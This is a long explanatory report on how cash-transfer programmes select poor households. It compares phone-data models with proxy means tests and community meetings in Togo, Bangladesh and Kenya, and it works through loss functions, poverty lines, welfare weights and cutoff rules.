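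The researchers trained the two models on a random three quarters of the surveyed households and tested them on the rest, repeating this 100 times. The number of places again equalled the size of the target group. The table shows the share of the poorest 21% that each method found.

| Method | Share of the poorest 21% found | Exclusion error |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 52% | 48% |
| Scorecard of ten questions | 42% | 58% |
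| Phone records | 32% | 68% |
| Private ratings by neighbours | 31% | 69% |
| Community meetings | 26% | 74% |
| Poorest administrative areas | 24% | 76% |
| Random selection | 21% | 79% |

Phone records did better than the community meetings, but they improved on a lottery by only 11 percentage points, while the proxy means test improved on it by 31. The order stayed the same when the researchers used each method to select the poorest 21% within each neighbourhood, which was the goal of the meetings.

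Aiken and colleagues suggest two reasons why phone records did worse in Cox's Bazar than in Togo. Cox's Bazar is a small area where households have fairly similar living standards, which makes them harder to tell apart. The Bangladesh test also kept the 6% of households without usable phone records and ranked them last, while the national simulation in Togo left such households out. The smaller area probably explains more of the difference, because 6% is too few households to account for such a low score.

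Community selection scored worst of the three main methods, but the researchers judged it by consumption per person, while the organisers had asked residents to name the households with the lowest socioeconomic status. Among households with similar consumption and other traits, the meetings were more likely to choose widows and widowers. Residents may have known about hardship that a consumption survey misses, or they may have valued other things.

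In a later survey of 1,100 households, people were 35 percentage points more likely to call the community process fair than the phone-based one. This is weak evidence about the methods themselves because the phone-based payments were over 30 times larger and had arrived months earlier, and the organisers had barely explained how the phone-based selection worked.

### When the cheaper method wins

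One clear advantage of phone records over interviews is their lower cost. In Bangladesh, the proxy means test cost about $1.25 for each household interviewed, plus $6,300 for training and equipment. Community meetings cost $2.33 per household, plus $19,300 in fixed costs. Once a phone model exists, scoring another household costs almost nothing. Both the phone model and the proxy means test also need a consumption survey to provide the outcome they are trained to predict, and that survey cost $46,600.

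For a programme with $5 million and 100,000 households to screen, screening would cost $177,900 with the proxy means test and $46,600 with phone records. Each of 21,000 recipients would get $229 with the proxy means test and $236 with phone records. Using phone records would raise each payment by 3%, but the programme would find 32% of the poorest households instead of 52%.

To decide whether such an exchange is worthwhile, Aiken and colleagues used a welfare function in which a dollar counts for less the more a person already has. With the weight they chose, a dollar for someone living on $1 a day counts eight times as much as a dollar for someone living on $2. They then expressed each method's gain as a share of the gain from perfect selection at no cost.

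| Method | Bangladesh | Togo |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 58.5% | 65.7% |
| Phone records | 45.1% | 68.1% |
| Community meetings | 38.8% | – |
| Poorest cantons | – | 61.8% |
| Random selection | 32.6% | 34.9% |

In Togo the phone model came out slightly ahead of the proxy means test. The researchers assumed a similar $5 million budget but 207,000 households to screen, so each recipient would get $82 with phone records and $78 with a proxy means test. A $4 difference cannot make up for a much worse selection, so the two selections must have been about equally good under this welfare function. Yet the proxy means test found 63% of the poorest 29%, and phone records found only 50%. This is probably because the welfare function gives most weight to the very poorest, while the exclusion error counts everyone in the target group equally.

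The Togo calculation may understate the cost of the proxy means test. The paper puts the cost of screening a household in Togo at $4.00, but its total of $311,650 equals fixed costs plus 207,000 interviews at $1.25 each. At $4.00 each, the total would be about $881,000, and each recipient would get about $69.

The better method depends on the budget per household screened. Suppose a programme has $15 for every household it screens and pays 21% of them. It could pay each recipient $71 without interviews, or $52 with interviews at $4.00 each. At the accuracy measured in Bangladesh, the two methods break even at this budget, so the proxy means test is worth its cost until interviews use more than about a quarter of the budget. At the accuracy measured in Togo, phone records are the better choice for any budget below $51 per household screened, although interviews would use only 8% of a $51 budget.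 If interviews cost $1.25, the break-even budget falls to $4 at the Bangladesh accuracy and $31 at the Togo accuracy.

The widely quoted estimate that phone-based targeting would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' programmes comes from these break-even points. For each of 95 countries, Aiken and colleagues divided the cash assistance budget by the number of households. Ten countries had less than $15 per household, 19 had between $15 and $51, and 66 had more. The 30% combines the first two groups, so it holds only if phone records work as well elsewhere as they did in Togo. If they work only as well as in Bangladesh, the share is about 10%.

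Both shares also depend on the assumptions that a country's whole cash assistance budget goes to one programme that screens every household, that an interview costs $4.00 (the median in an earlier review of costs), and that the government pays once. In practice, governments often use the same interviews for several years, which lowers the annual cost of a proxy means test but makes it less accurate. The Togo break-even point is weaker still because its sample excludes the third of surveyed households without a matching phone number, who were poorer on average. However, the calculation leaves out the time people spend answering questions, which would add about 9% to the cost of a proxy means test.

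Which method is better also depends on the welfare function. In the Togo data, the proxy means test becomes the better method again if the very poorest are given much more weight. Two governments with the same budget and data could therefore reasonably choose different methods.

### Afghanistan, and programmes since 2025

An earlier study, *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2022), tested whether phone records could replace the surveys used by a government programme in Afghanistan that offered a large package of support to the "ultra-poor". It matched households from the programme to one operator's records. Phone data separated eligible from ineligible households nearly as accurately as survey measures of consumption or wealth, and combining phone and survey data was more accurate than using either alone. *Poverty Mapping* (2026),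 a review of the field, gives the combination a score of 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

In Bangladesh, by contrast, adding phone data to the proxy means test did not improve it. The test was much stronger there, so phone records may have had little to add. The Afghan result is therefore not a reliable guide to how much a government with a good registry would gain from phone data.

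GiveDirectly has since used phone-based targeting elsewhere. A 2025 pilot in Mzuzu, Malawi, reached 12,800 low-income households with a budget of $1.5 million. J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data* reports that the method cut the time needed to deliver aid from nine months to three and a half, and operating costs by 40%. J-PAL gives no error rates for Mzuzu, so these results don't show how accurate the targeting was. GiveDirectly also used phone-based tools for about 50,000 recipients in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

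GiveDirectly's *Five things we've learned using mobile data and AI/ML* (2025) concludes that the approach often outperforms traditional methods and is cheaper and faster. The studies support the claims about cost and speed. They found phone records more accurate than maps and community meetings, but less accurate than a fresh proxy means test. Emily Aiken and Joshua Blumenstock worked on all three studies and helped to build the systems in Togo and Bangladesh, and GiveDirectly helped to fund the Bangladesh research. Evaluations by other teams would therefore be useful, although the Bangladesh results hardly favour the researchers' own method.

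A government that wants to copy the approach also needs phone companies to cooperate. In Bangladesh, the researchers needed permission from the telecoms regulator and data from four operators. GiveDirectly lists standard procedures for approval and data sharing among the requirements for using the method more widely.

### What "better" was measured against

Each study compared its methods with a different standard of who was poor.

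| Comparison | Who counted as poor | Who was in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Togo, rural programme | The 29% with the lowest proxy means test scores | Phone users |
| Togo, national simulation | The 29% with the lowest consumption | Households with an active phone number |
| Bangladesh | The 21% with the lowest consumption | All surveyed households |
| Afghanistan | Households that met the programme's definition of ultra-poor | Households with phone records |

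In the rural programme, the phone model was trained and judged against a proxy means test, which is itself only an estimate of consumption. The test explained 48% of the variation in consumption across Togo, and a version designed for rural areas explained only 17% there. Among rural households in the 2018–19 survey, phone-based predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with proxy means test scores but only 0.31 with consumption. The model found 47% of the poor in the rural programme, and this figure would probably be lower if the researchers had been able to measure consumption. The comparison between methods is more reliable than that figure, because when the researchers replaced consumption with the proxy means test in the national simulation, every method looked more accurate but the phone model's position relative to the others barely changed.

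In Bangladesh, consumption defined who was poor, so the targeting methods were judged against it. In Afghanistan, consumption was itself one of the predictors being compared, and all of them were judged against the programme's own definition of who was poor. Phone records were nearly as accurate as consumption by that definition, but this does not mean that they measure consumption well. In Bangladesh, where the model was used to predict consumption, the correlation between rankings by predicted and measured consumption was only 0.23.

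None of these standards measured who had lost income in the crisis, although Novissi began as relief for people whom the lockdown had stopped from working. Phone records might not have helped much to identify who had lost income. J-PAL describes a 2026 study of four countries in which phone records predicted lasting conditions, such as a household's assets, better than changeable ones, such as whether people had enough to eat.

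## Choosing what the model is trained to do

The measured accuracy of phone records depended on how researchers defined the poor, and training a model involves the same kind of choice. Before anyone sets a cutoff, analysts choose the label the model should predict, the poverty line that defines the poor, and the loss function, which is a formula for how bad each kind of mistake is. Training then looks for the predictions with the lowest total loss. A different label, line or loss function can change which households a programme pays first, or how many fall below a given cutoff. These choices therefore settle part of the tradeoff between exclusion and inclusion errors before a minister sees any options.

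### The label

The usual label is consumption per person. Suppose an elderly couple lives on $5.00 a day in total, and a couple with four children lives on $12.00. Per person, the elderly couple has $2.50 and the family has $2.00, so the family is poorer. If a child counts as half an adult, the family has the needs of four adults and $3.00 for each, so the elderly couple is poorer. A model trained on consumption per person will therefore treat children as a stronger sign of poverty than a model trained on the adjusted measure.

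Analysts also have to decide whether to count each household once or each person once. In *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026) trained transfer rules on surveys from 34 countries and weighted each household by its size, so a family of eight counted four times as much as a couple. They forgot to specify this weighting in their original plan and added it later.

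Wealth and hunger are possible labels too. An asset index measures lasting wealth, while hunger can come and go within a season, so a family with a brick house may score well on assets but go hungry after a failed harvest. Linden McBride, Christopher Barrett and others argue, in a paper summarised by St. Mary's College of Maryland (2021), that identifying poor people and identifying malnourished people require different data and methods. They also distinguish structural deprivation, which lasts because a household owns and earns little, from stochastic deprivation, which follows a shock such as illness or drought. Roofs and schooling hardly change from month to month, so a model that uses only such traits cannot do much to predict a label that does.

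Analysts could also train a model to reproduce local residents' rankings. Residents in Cox's Bazar tended to favour widows and widowers, so a model trained on their choices would give widowhood extra weight. An evaluator who defined poverty by consumption would count some of the resulting selections as errors.

Even after analysts choose consumption as the measure of poverty, the result depends on how they ask about it. A 2007–08 survey in Tanzania randomly assigned households to eight versions of the consumption questionnaire, some using a diary and others asking households to recall what they had consumed over the past week, fortnight or longer. In the survey, 44% of the recall households and 37% of the diary households fell below a poverty line of $1.25 a day, probably because people forget some of what they consumed. Dietrich, Malerba and Gassmann (2024), in *Predicting social assistance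 beneficiaries*, trained one model on the recall data and another on the diary data, then applied both to the same test households. The recall model classified 53% of them as poor and the diary model 39%. The recall model had lower exclusion error and higher inclusion error, so the questionnaire design changed the tradeoff even though the poverty line stayed the same.

The season in which households are surveyed also matters. In the Malawian survey the same researchers used, 61% of households interviewed around the harvest were poor, compared with 69% in the lean months. The increase was larger for small households, so a model trained only on harvest data would tend to miss some of them.

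### The poverty line

An ordinary proxy means test predicts consumption without using a poverty line, and officials apply the line afterwards as a cutoff. If analysts instead train the model to tell poor households from non-poor ones, the line determines the training labels, so moving it can change how the model ranks households.

In a hypothetical population, day labourers have median consumption of $2.50 a day, but their work is irregular and the standard deviation of their log consumption is 0.6. Junior clerks have a median of $2.30 and a standard deviation of 0.2. With a poverty line of $2.00, 35% of the labourers and 24% of the clerks are poor, so a programme that pays the households most likely to be poor would start with the labourers. With a line of $3.00, the shares are 62% and 91%, and it would start with the clerks. A regression of log consumption would put the clerks first in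 both cases, because their average log consumption is lower.

The World Bank made a change of this kind in 2025, when it replaced its extreme poverty line of $2.15 a day, in 2017 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries, with a line of $3.00 in 2021 dollars. New price data account for only part of the increase, since the Bank also raised the real standard of living that the line represents. The change raised the number of people counted as extremely poor in 2022 by about 125 million. Sahoo and colleagues calculated the cost of bringing poverty down to 1% in each country they studied, and the new line raised that cost by 64%.

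### What minimising squared error does

Most proxy means tests use the squared-error loss:

loss = (actual log consumption − predicted log consumption)²

The prediction that minimizes squared error in log consumption is the average for households with the same traits. This measure counts overestimates and underestimates equally, and errors about rich households as much as errors about poor ones. In the hypothetical country with median consumption of $3.00, a household living on $9.00 typically gets a prediction of $5.20, and one living on $2.00 gets $2.45. With the cutoff at the poverty line of $2.19, the first error is harmless because the programme still rightly turns the household away, but the second excludes a poor household. Yet the squared error is about seven times as large for the first household, so an analyst who chooses between two formulas by squared error may well prefer the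 one that predicts rich households' consumption more accurately.

Sahoo and colleagues note that this procedure has no obvious formal link to any measure of welfare. Welfare depends on what people have after the transfers, and therefore on the size of the payments, the budget and how much each person needs the money. The squared-error formula includes none of these. A model with a smaller squared error usually targets better because it captures more information about households, but this is not guaranteed.

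Analysts can also calculate the loss on households left out of the fitting, as in cross-validation. McBride and Nichols (2018), in *Retooling Poverty Targeting Using Out-of-Sample Validation and Machine Learning*, reworked a poverty assessment tool of the US Agency for International Development to minimise errors on such households, and report that this can substantially improve its performance on new households. *Machine Learning Models That Are Commonly Used*, part of the World Bank's *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, is more cautious about a 2016 version of the study, which covered Bolivia, Malawi and Timor-Leste. It reports that machine learning did better than regression on one performance measure and worse on another, and that McBride and Nichols attributed the modest gains to limited data. Testing on new households does not help an official decide which errors matter more.

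### Counting one error more than the other

Quantile regression replaces the squared error with the "pinball" loss, which charges different prices for predictions that are too high and too low:

loss = τ × (actual − predicted), if the prediction is too low

loss = (1 − τ) × (predicted − actual), if the prediction is too high

The analyst chooses τ, a number between 0 and 1. At 0.5, the penalties for predicting too high and too low are equal, and the prediction is the median for households with the same traits. At 0.3, predicting too high is penalised more than twice as heavily as predicting too low, so the prediction falls to the amount that only 30% of similar households live below. A programme that selects households with predictions below the poverty line then selects every household with more than a 30% chance of being poor.

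Weighted classification gets to the same place more directly. The analyst trains the model to estimate each household's chance of being poor and states how many times worse it is to miss a poor household than to pay a non-poor one. If that number is w, then:

total loss = w × poor households missed + non-poor households paid

select the household if its chance of being poor > 1 ÷ (1 + w)

If both errors are equally bad, the programme should pay households with more than a 50% chance of being poor. If missing a poor household is three times as bad as paying a non-poor one, the threshold falls to 25%. Quantile regression with τ = 0.3 corresponds to treating a missed poor household as 2.33 times as bad (w = 2.33). Ordinary regression on log consumption, with the poverty line as its cutoff, corresponds to a w of about 1, because the mean and median are equal when the errors are normally distributed.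 Governments that use ordinary regression have therefore treated the two errors as equally bad, usually without discussing it.

The F2 score is a measure for comparing finished models. It runs from 0 to 1 and counts a missed poor household four times as heavily as a paid non-poor one:

F2 = 5 × poor reached ÷ (5 × poor reached + 4 × poor missed + non-poor paid)

The related F1 score counts the two errors equally. The Matthews correlation coefficient is another balanced measure. It is the correlation between being poor and being selected, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The next table applies F2 and the Matthews coefficient to 1,000 households from the hypothetical country, 300 of them below the $2.19 poverty line.

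| Rule | Coverage | Exclusion error | Inclusion error | F2 | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, cutoff at the line | 23% | 47% | 30% | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Quantile regression (τ = 0.3), cutoff at the line | 41% | 23% | 44% | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Either regression, 300 places | 30% | 36% | 36% | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Pay everyone | 100% | 0% | 70% | 0.68 | 0 |

Quantile regression cuts the exclusion error in half, but only because it selects almost twice as many households. With 300 places, quantile and ordinary regression select exactly the same households, because in this country the quantile version lowers every household's prediction by the same proportion. Paying everyone gets a better F2 score than ordinary regression. F2 does not take the budget into account, so it can favour a programme that exceeds it.

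The World Bank's test of 19 algorithms on African surveys produced the same pattern with real data. One algorithm was among the best on F2 but did badly on the Matthews coefficient and on the root mean squared error, the standard measure of prediction accuracy. It was one of the best on F1 and F2 when a poverty line served as the cutoff, but one of the worst when the programme had a fixed number of places. The World Bank's book does not explain the reversal, but the algorithm belongs to a group of five, four of which are quantile regressions. It probably did well on F2 largely by selecting more households, which it cannot do when the number of places is fixed.

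The same question applies to the main evidence for quantile methods. *A poor means test?* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2018) compared several versions of the proxy means test in nine African countries. Methods that focus on the poor, such as quantile regression, generally did better than the standard version. But the standard version selected fewer than half as many households as were poor, so a method could do much better by selecting more. Quantile regression is therefore useful for a government that pays everyone below a line and has the money to do so. A government with a fixed number of places should expect less from it, although the method can still improve the ranking where some groups vary much more than others, as with the labourers and clerks.

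### Poverty rate or poverty gap

The loss functions so far concern predictions or selections. Sahoo and colleagues instead trained models to minimise the poverty expected to remain after the transfers, letting payments vary between households within a budget. They compared two measures of poverty. The poverty rate is the share of people below the poverty line, and the poverty gap is the average amount by which people fall short of it, counting those above the line as zero.

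An example with three households shows how much the two can differ. The poverty line is $2.00 a day and the programme has $0.50 a day to spend. A model predicts that household A lives on $1.00, B on $1.50 and C on $1.90. Each household's actual consumption follows a bell curve around its prediction, with a standard deviation of $0.50.

| | Household A | Household B | Household C | Expected number poor | Expected total shortfall |
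|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being poor before transfers | 98% | 84% | 58% | 2.40 | $1.80 |
| After minimising the poverty rate: C gets $0.50 | 98% | 84% | 21% | 2.03 | $1.61 |
| After minimising the poverty gap: A gets $0.50 | 84% | 84% | 58% | 2.26 | $1.34 |

To minimise the poverty rate, the programme gives all the money to C, the least poor household. A payment lowers the rate only if it lifts someone over the line, and C is the most likely to be just short of it. Giving A the same $0.50 would probably leave it poor, so the rate would not fall. To minimise the poverty gap, the programme gives all the money to A. An extra cent narrows the gap whenever the recipient is still below the line, so each cent should go to the household most likely to still be poor. After A has received $0.50, its chance of being poor has fallen to B's, and the two would share any further money.

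The second result depends on the uncertainty. If officials knew everyone's consumption exactly, a dollar paid to any poor household would close a dollar of the gap, so officials trying to minimise the gap would have no reason to prefer A to C.

Sahoo and colleagues prove general versions of both results. They call a family of policies "weakly equitable" if, whenever the budget grows, a group that is poorer after the transfers so far gets at least as much of the extra money as a better-off group. Their first theorem shows that for every nonconvex loss function, some population exists in which the best policy is not weakly equitable. Under a nonconvex loss, the benefit of an extra dollar does not steadily shrink as a household gets richer. The poverty rate is one example, because a transfer has no benefit until it brings the household up to the line. The second theorem shows that for convex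 losses such as the poverty gap, the best policy is weakly equitable in every population, provided that the proxies are imperfect and, for the gap, that the average budget per person is below the poverty line. They also show that minimising the gap has the same solution as minimising the highest poverty rate left in any group of households with the same traits.

In the 34 surveys, the fairer policies, which were trained on the gap, also reduced the poverty rate slightly more cheaply than policies trained on the rate itself. To minimise the rate, the model has to estimate how many households of each type live at each exact level of consumption, which takes much more data than estimating the quantiles needed to minimise the gap. A better method for minimising the rate might reverse the result, but a government has little reason to wait for one, because even a perfectly estimated rate-minimising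 policy could pass over the poorest.

The advantage of training on the poverty gap over using a proxy means test depends on what the programme can pay. When every recipient had to get the same amount, and the researchers chose the amount that reduced the gap most, a proxy means test did about as well as a model trained on the gap, and better for the most ambitious targets. With a typical payment of 20% of poor people's average consumption, the test could not reduce poverty much at any budget. So for a programme with one fixed payment, the size of the payment mattered more than replacing squared error as the training objective.

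Yamin also trains on poverty after transfers, using the squared distance between the poverty line and what a household has after its payment. This loss gives large shortfalls extra weight and penalizes payments that lift a household above the line. Yamin defends the penalty with a study from Indonesia, where payments to ineligible households were associated with more crime and less participation in community groups, while failures to pay eligible households had no clear association with either. This is thin evidence for a general rule, since the study could not show that the payments caused the crime. In Ethiopia and Mali, the penalty led the policy to leave part of the budget unspent because further payments were expected to overshoot the line. With an alternative loss that counts only shortfalls, the policy spent the money.

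### Weighing gains by how poor people are

Every poverty measure gives no value to gains above the line. Welfare functions avoid the break at the line by giving a value to every dollar. The most common version adds up the following formula over all households:

W(y) = y^(1 − ρ) ÷ (1 − ρ), or log y when ρ = 1

Here y is consumption per person. The formula is called constant relative risk aversion because economists also use it to describe attitudes to gambles. In a welfare function, ρ measures aversion to inequality. The value of a small extra payment is proportional to 1 ÷ y^ρ, so when one person consumes twice as much as another, a dollar is worth 2^ρ times as much to the poorer one. The comparison of phone records and interviews in Togo and Bangladesh used a ρ of 3, which produced its eightfold weight.

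| ρ | Value of a dollar at $1.00 compared with $2.00 | At $1.50 compared with $2.50 | At $2.10 compared with $2.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.78 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.63 | 1.15 |

If the poverty line is $2.15, paying a household at $2.20 instead of one at $2.10 produces one inclusion error and one exclusion error, but even at a ρ of 3 it reduces the social value of the payment by only about 13%. Paying a household at $2.00 instead of one at $1.00 reduces that value by 88%, but it changes neither error rate because both households are poor.

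Dietrich and colleagues found that judging models by welfare instead of accuracy can reverse their ranking. In Malawi, a gradient boosting model explained 62% of the variation in consumption and classified 81% of households correctly, compared with 58% and 80% for a linear regression. Under a welfare function with a fixed total budget, the gradient boosting model lost more welfare relative to perfect selection. Most of the difference came from the size of the payments, because a model that classifies more households as poor divides the same money among more people. In Tanzania, a model trained on recall data lost up to five percentage points more welfare than one trained on diaries, almost 30% of its total loss, although the two were about equally precise. The simulation divides a fixed budget equally among recipients, so a programme with a fixed payment and a flexible budget would not see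 the same effect.

No experiment can settle the right value of ρ. Researchers estimate ρ from tax systems or from people's answers to hypothetical choices, but these estimates describe what people have chosen, and a government may want more or less redistribution than its tax code implies. If ρ is zero, a dollar counts the same whoever receives it, so there is no case for targeting poor people.

The choice between a welfare function and a poverty measure may matter less than it seems. Sahoo and colleagues trained some policies to minimise the poverty gap and others to maximise average log consumption, the welfare function with a ρ of 1. On the same budgets, the gap-minimising policies raised average log consumption by only 1% less. Households that are likely to be poor are also the ones for which an extra dollar is worth most, and the available proxies could identify few households just above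 the line. The payments differed more. In Togo, the welfare-maximising policy made more large payments, including some above $2.15 a day, which a policy trained only to reduce poverty would never make. The comparison used budgets large enough to bring extreme poverty down to 1%, many times what most programmes have, and a ρ of 1, well below the 3 used in the Togo and Bangladesh study.

### The poorest or those who gain most

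All these calculations assume that a dollar raises everyone's consumption by a dollar. But one household may use a grant to start a business, while another, with no working-age members, spends it and returns to its earlier level of consumption. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) asked whether a programme should pay the poorest people or those who would benefit most.

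The researchers used a GiveDirectly programme in Siaya, a rural county in western Kenya, that paid about $1,000, or 75% of a household's average annual spending, to every household with a thatched roof in villages chosen at random. Interviewers returned 9 to 31 months after the scheduled start of payments, and the study covered 4,749 eligible households in treated and untreated villages. The researchers used a machine learning method called a generalized random forest to predict each household's consumption without the payment and how much the payment would raise it, based on 16 traits recorded beforehand, such as household size and assets. They then split the sample in half by each prediction and measured the actual outcomes in each half.

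Without a payment, the most deprived half consumed 45% less per person than the half that would gain most. With a payment, consumption rose 64% more in the half that gained most than in the most deprived half. The differences in asset and income gains were similar but smaller. Household size was by far the best predictor of both deprivation and gains. Larger households were less deprived without the payment and gained more from it, perhaps because they could spare someone to try a new venture. Households headed by young or old people were more often among the most deprived.

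To weigh the two aims, the researchers used a relative of the ρ formula in which aversion to inequality depends on absolute differences in consumption. They chose it because a few of their predictions were negative, and they report similar results with the ρ version. At the strongest aversion they considered, a person would accept a certain $33 instead of a coin toss for $100. Even then, 64% of the households they would choose to maximise welfare were outside the most deprived half when the outcome was consumption, and 41% when it was income. A planner who had to pay one half or the other would choose the most deprived only if averse enough to accept about $36 instead of the coin toss. People in a Nairobi laboratory were much less cautious and valued the coin toss at about $49.

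A person's attitude to a $100 gamble is weak evidence of how much a government should favour the poor, and the researchers accept that a planner may care more about inequality than the laboratory figures imply. Their conclusion also concerns households that were already poor. Only 35–40% of households in these villages were eligible, and all of them had thatched roofs, so "less deprived" means less deprived within that group. The conclusion does not support moving money from poor households to comfortable ones.

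Other objections concern what the study measured. Every household got the same amount regardless of size, and the researchers counted each household's total gain, so a large family's gain could look big even when it was small per person. On an index of food security, based on questions such as how often people skipped meals, the most deprived households gained as much as those predicted to gain most. On total food consumption, they gained about half as much. The choice of label therefore matters here too, and a government worried mainly about hunger could read the Kenyan data as support for paying the poorest. Payments also raised neighbours' incomes, and the researchers could test only indirectly whether these spillovers explained some of the apparent gains.

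The results may not carry over to other places. The study covers one programme in an area with little inequality between neighbours, over less than three years. Haushofer and colleagues mention a study in Niger by Premand and Schnitzer that found no such tradeoff. Paul Niehaus, who co-founded GiveDirectly, co-authored both the Kenyan study and the work by Sahoo and colleagues, though the researchers registered their analysis plan before estimating the effects.

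Few governments could copy the method, because it needs a randomised trial with thousands of households and simpler tools gave misleading results. When the researchers replaced the random forest with ordinary regression, the predicted gains for the selected households were 151% larger, but the actual gains were 20% smaller. The regression had fitted chance variation in the data, which made some households look both very poor and very responsive.

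Perhaps the most serious objection is that a household may gain little because of the same disadvantages that made it poor. In Siaya, widows and households with few working-age adults gained less in consumption, assets and income from the payments. A programme that maximised gains would pass them over and widen the gap between them and other households. Haushofer and colleagues raise this concern and suggest that such households may need longer or larger support, or a different kind of help.

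## Setting the cutoff and the number of places

Once a model has ranked households, officials have to decide how far down the list to pay. The best cutoff depends on how bad it is to miss a poor household compared with paying a non-poor one, and on whether adding recipients means smaller payments.

### Deriving the cutoff

Suppose a model gives a household a probability p of being poor. Let c_E be the cost of missing a poor household and c_I the cost of paying one that is not poor. If the programme pays the household, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p. If it turns the household away, it makes a mistake with probability p. The expected costs are:

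expected cost of paying = (1 − p) × c_I

expected cost of not paying = p × c_E

Paying is the better choice when its expected cost is no larger than the cost of not paying. Rearranging gives the threshold that weighted classification uses, written in terms of the two costs:

select the household if p ≥ c_I ÷ (c_I + c_E)

If missing a poor household is four times as bad as paying a non-poor one, the cutoff for the predicted probability of being poor is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2. The programme should then pay any household with at least a one-in-five chance of being poor, even if it is probably not poor. Raising a probability cutoff excludes more households, whereas raising a cutoff on predicted consumption includes more.

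Officials can also apply this threshold to the probabilities from an ordinary model. Elkan (2001) recommends this in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* because changing the mix of training examples to reflect how serious each kind of error is has little effect on some standard methods. Applying the threshold afterward also keeps the ratio visible and lets ministers change it without retraining the model.

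A full cost table has four entries, one for each combination of household type and decision, but Elkan shows that a single number determines the decision. The four entries must still be measured from the same baseline. Elkan points out that the cost table for a dataset of German loan applicants gets this wrong. It assigns the bank a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one, although refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money in both cases.

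A transfer programme needs the same care, because a payment costs the budget the same whoever receives it. Suppose a dollar is worth 2 to a poor household, 1 to a non-poor one, and 1.20 in the government's best other use. Missing a poor household wastes 0.80 per dollar and paying a non-poor one wastes 0.20, so the ratio is four and the cutoff is 0.2. If the other use is worth 1.50, both mistakes waste 0.50 and the cutoff rises to 0.5. A government therefore has reason to raise the cutoff when money becomes scarcer, even if it cares about poor people as much as before.

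### The ratio behind a cutoff

The formula also works backwards. A programme that selects households at a probability cutoff of c has acted as though:

cost of missing a poor household ÷ cost of paying a non-poor one = (1 − c) ÷ c

Doctors use the same relation. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on evaluating medical tests, gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

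Most officials never see a household's probability of being poor, because a proxy means test gives them only predicted consumption. In the hypothetical country with median consumption of $3.00, a poverty line of $2.19 and proxies that explain half the variation, a household with a prediction of exactly $2.19 has a 50% chance of being poor. The next table gives the same probability for a household at each of four cutoffs.

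| How officials set the cutoff | Cutoff on predicted consumption | Chance of being poor at the cutoff | Implied ratio | Coverage | Exclusion error | Inclusion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places for 15% of households | $1.93 | 62% | 0.6 | 15% | 61% | 23% |
| At the poverty line | $2.19 | 50% | 1 | 23% | 47% | 30% |
| One place per poor household | $2.40 | 41% | 1.4 | 30% | 36% | 36% |
| Missing is four times as bad | $3.13 | 20% | 4 | 54% | 12% | 51% |

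With places for only 15% of households, the programme acts as though missing a poor household were less serious than paying a non-poor one. Few people would defend that weighting. It usually results from a small budget, so it reflects what the finance ministry would fund more than what the programme's staff believe. However, treating a missed poor household as four times as serious as paying a non-poor one would be expensive. The programme would pay 54% of households in a country where 30% are poor, and about half of its recipients would not be poor.

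The rule works only if the predicted probabilities are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 20% of households with a predicted 20% chance of being poor are actually poor. If a drought pushes many families into poverty after the survey, households with a predicted 20% chance may really have a 35% chance. Officials who keep the cutoff at 0.2 would then turn away households that qualify under their own ratio.

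Many analysts evaluate models as though the two mistakes were equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to classify the performance measures in 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024. At two of the three, the most common measure was accuracy, the share of cases that a model classifies correctly, which gives the two mistakes equal weight (a ratio of one).

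Flores and colleagues propose scores for models when people know only roughly how much worse one mistake is than the other. If ministers can agree that missing a poor household is between two and nine times as bad as paying a non-poor one, the relevant cutoffs run from 0.33 down to 0.1, and analysts can compare models by their average losses over that range. These scores suit programmes that can judge each household separately. When the number of places is fixed, the programme pays the households most likely to be poor, whatever the ratio between the two mistakes, though that ratio still matters in deciding how many places there will be.

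### How many places

In the invented district, going from 300 places to 450 is worthwhile only if missing a poor household is at least about 1.7 times as bad as including a non-poor one. The cutoff formula gives the same ratio, because the added households have on average a 37% chance of being poor. The table gives the break-even ratio for every step, including the first 150 places and the move to paying everyone.

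| Places added | Poor households added | Non-poor households added | Share poor | Worth adding if the ratio is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first 150 | 110 | 40 | 73% | 0.4 |
| 151 to 300 | 70 | 80 | 47% | 1.1 |
| 301 to 450 | 55 | 95 | 37% | 1.7 |
| 451 to 1,000 | 65 | 485 | 12% | 7.5 |

Only a ratio above 7.5 would justify paying all 1,000 households instead of 450, assuming that the programme must choose among these four sizes.

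This calculation assumes that the government finds new money for each new place. It also counts every missed household equally, however poor it is. A welfare function gives more weight to poorer households and can show what happens when adding recipients means smaller payments.

Suppose the district has a fixed budget of $150 a day. To keep the sums simple, each household is one person, all 300 poor households live on $1.50 a day, and the other 700 live on $3.00. With 300 places, each recipient gets $0.50. Using log utility, the welfare function with an inequality aversion (ρ) of 1, the total gain is:

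180 × ln(2.00 ÷ 1.50) + 120 × ln(3.50 ÷ 3.00) = 51.8 + 18.5 = 70.3

The next table gives the same calculation for the other programme sizes and for ρ = 3. The units differ between the two values of ρ, so only figures in the same column can be compared.

| Places | Payment a day | Total gain, ρ = 1 | Total gain, ρ = 3 | Gain to poor households only, ρ = 1 | Gain to poor households only, ρ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
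| 150 | $1.00 | 67.7 | 16.6 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| 300 | $0.50 | **70.3** | 19.3 | 51.8 | **17.5** |
| 450 | $0.33 | 69.8 | **19.5** | 47.2 | 17.3 |
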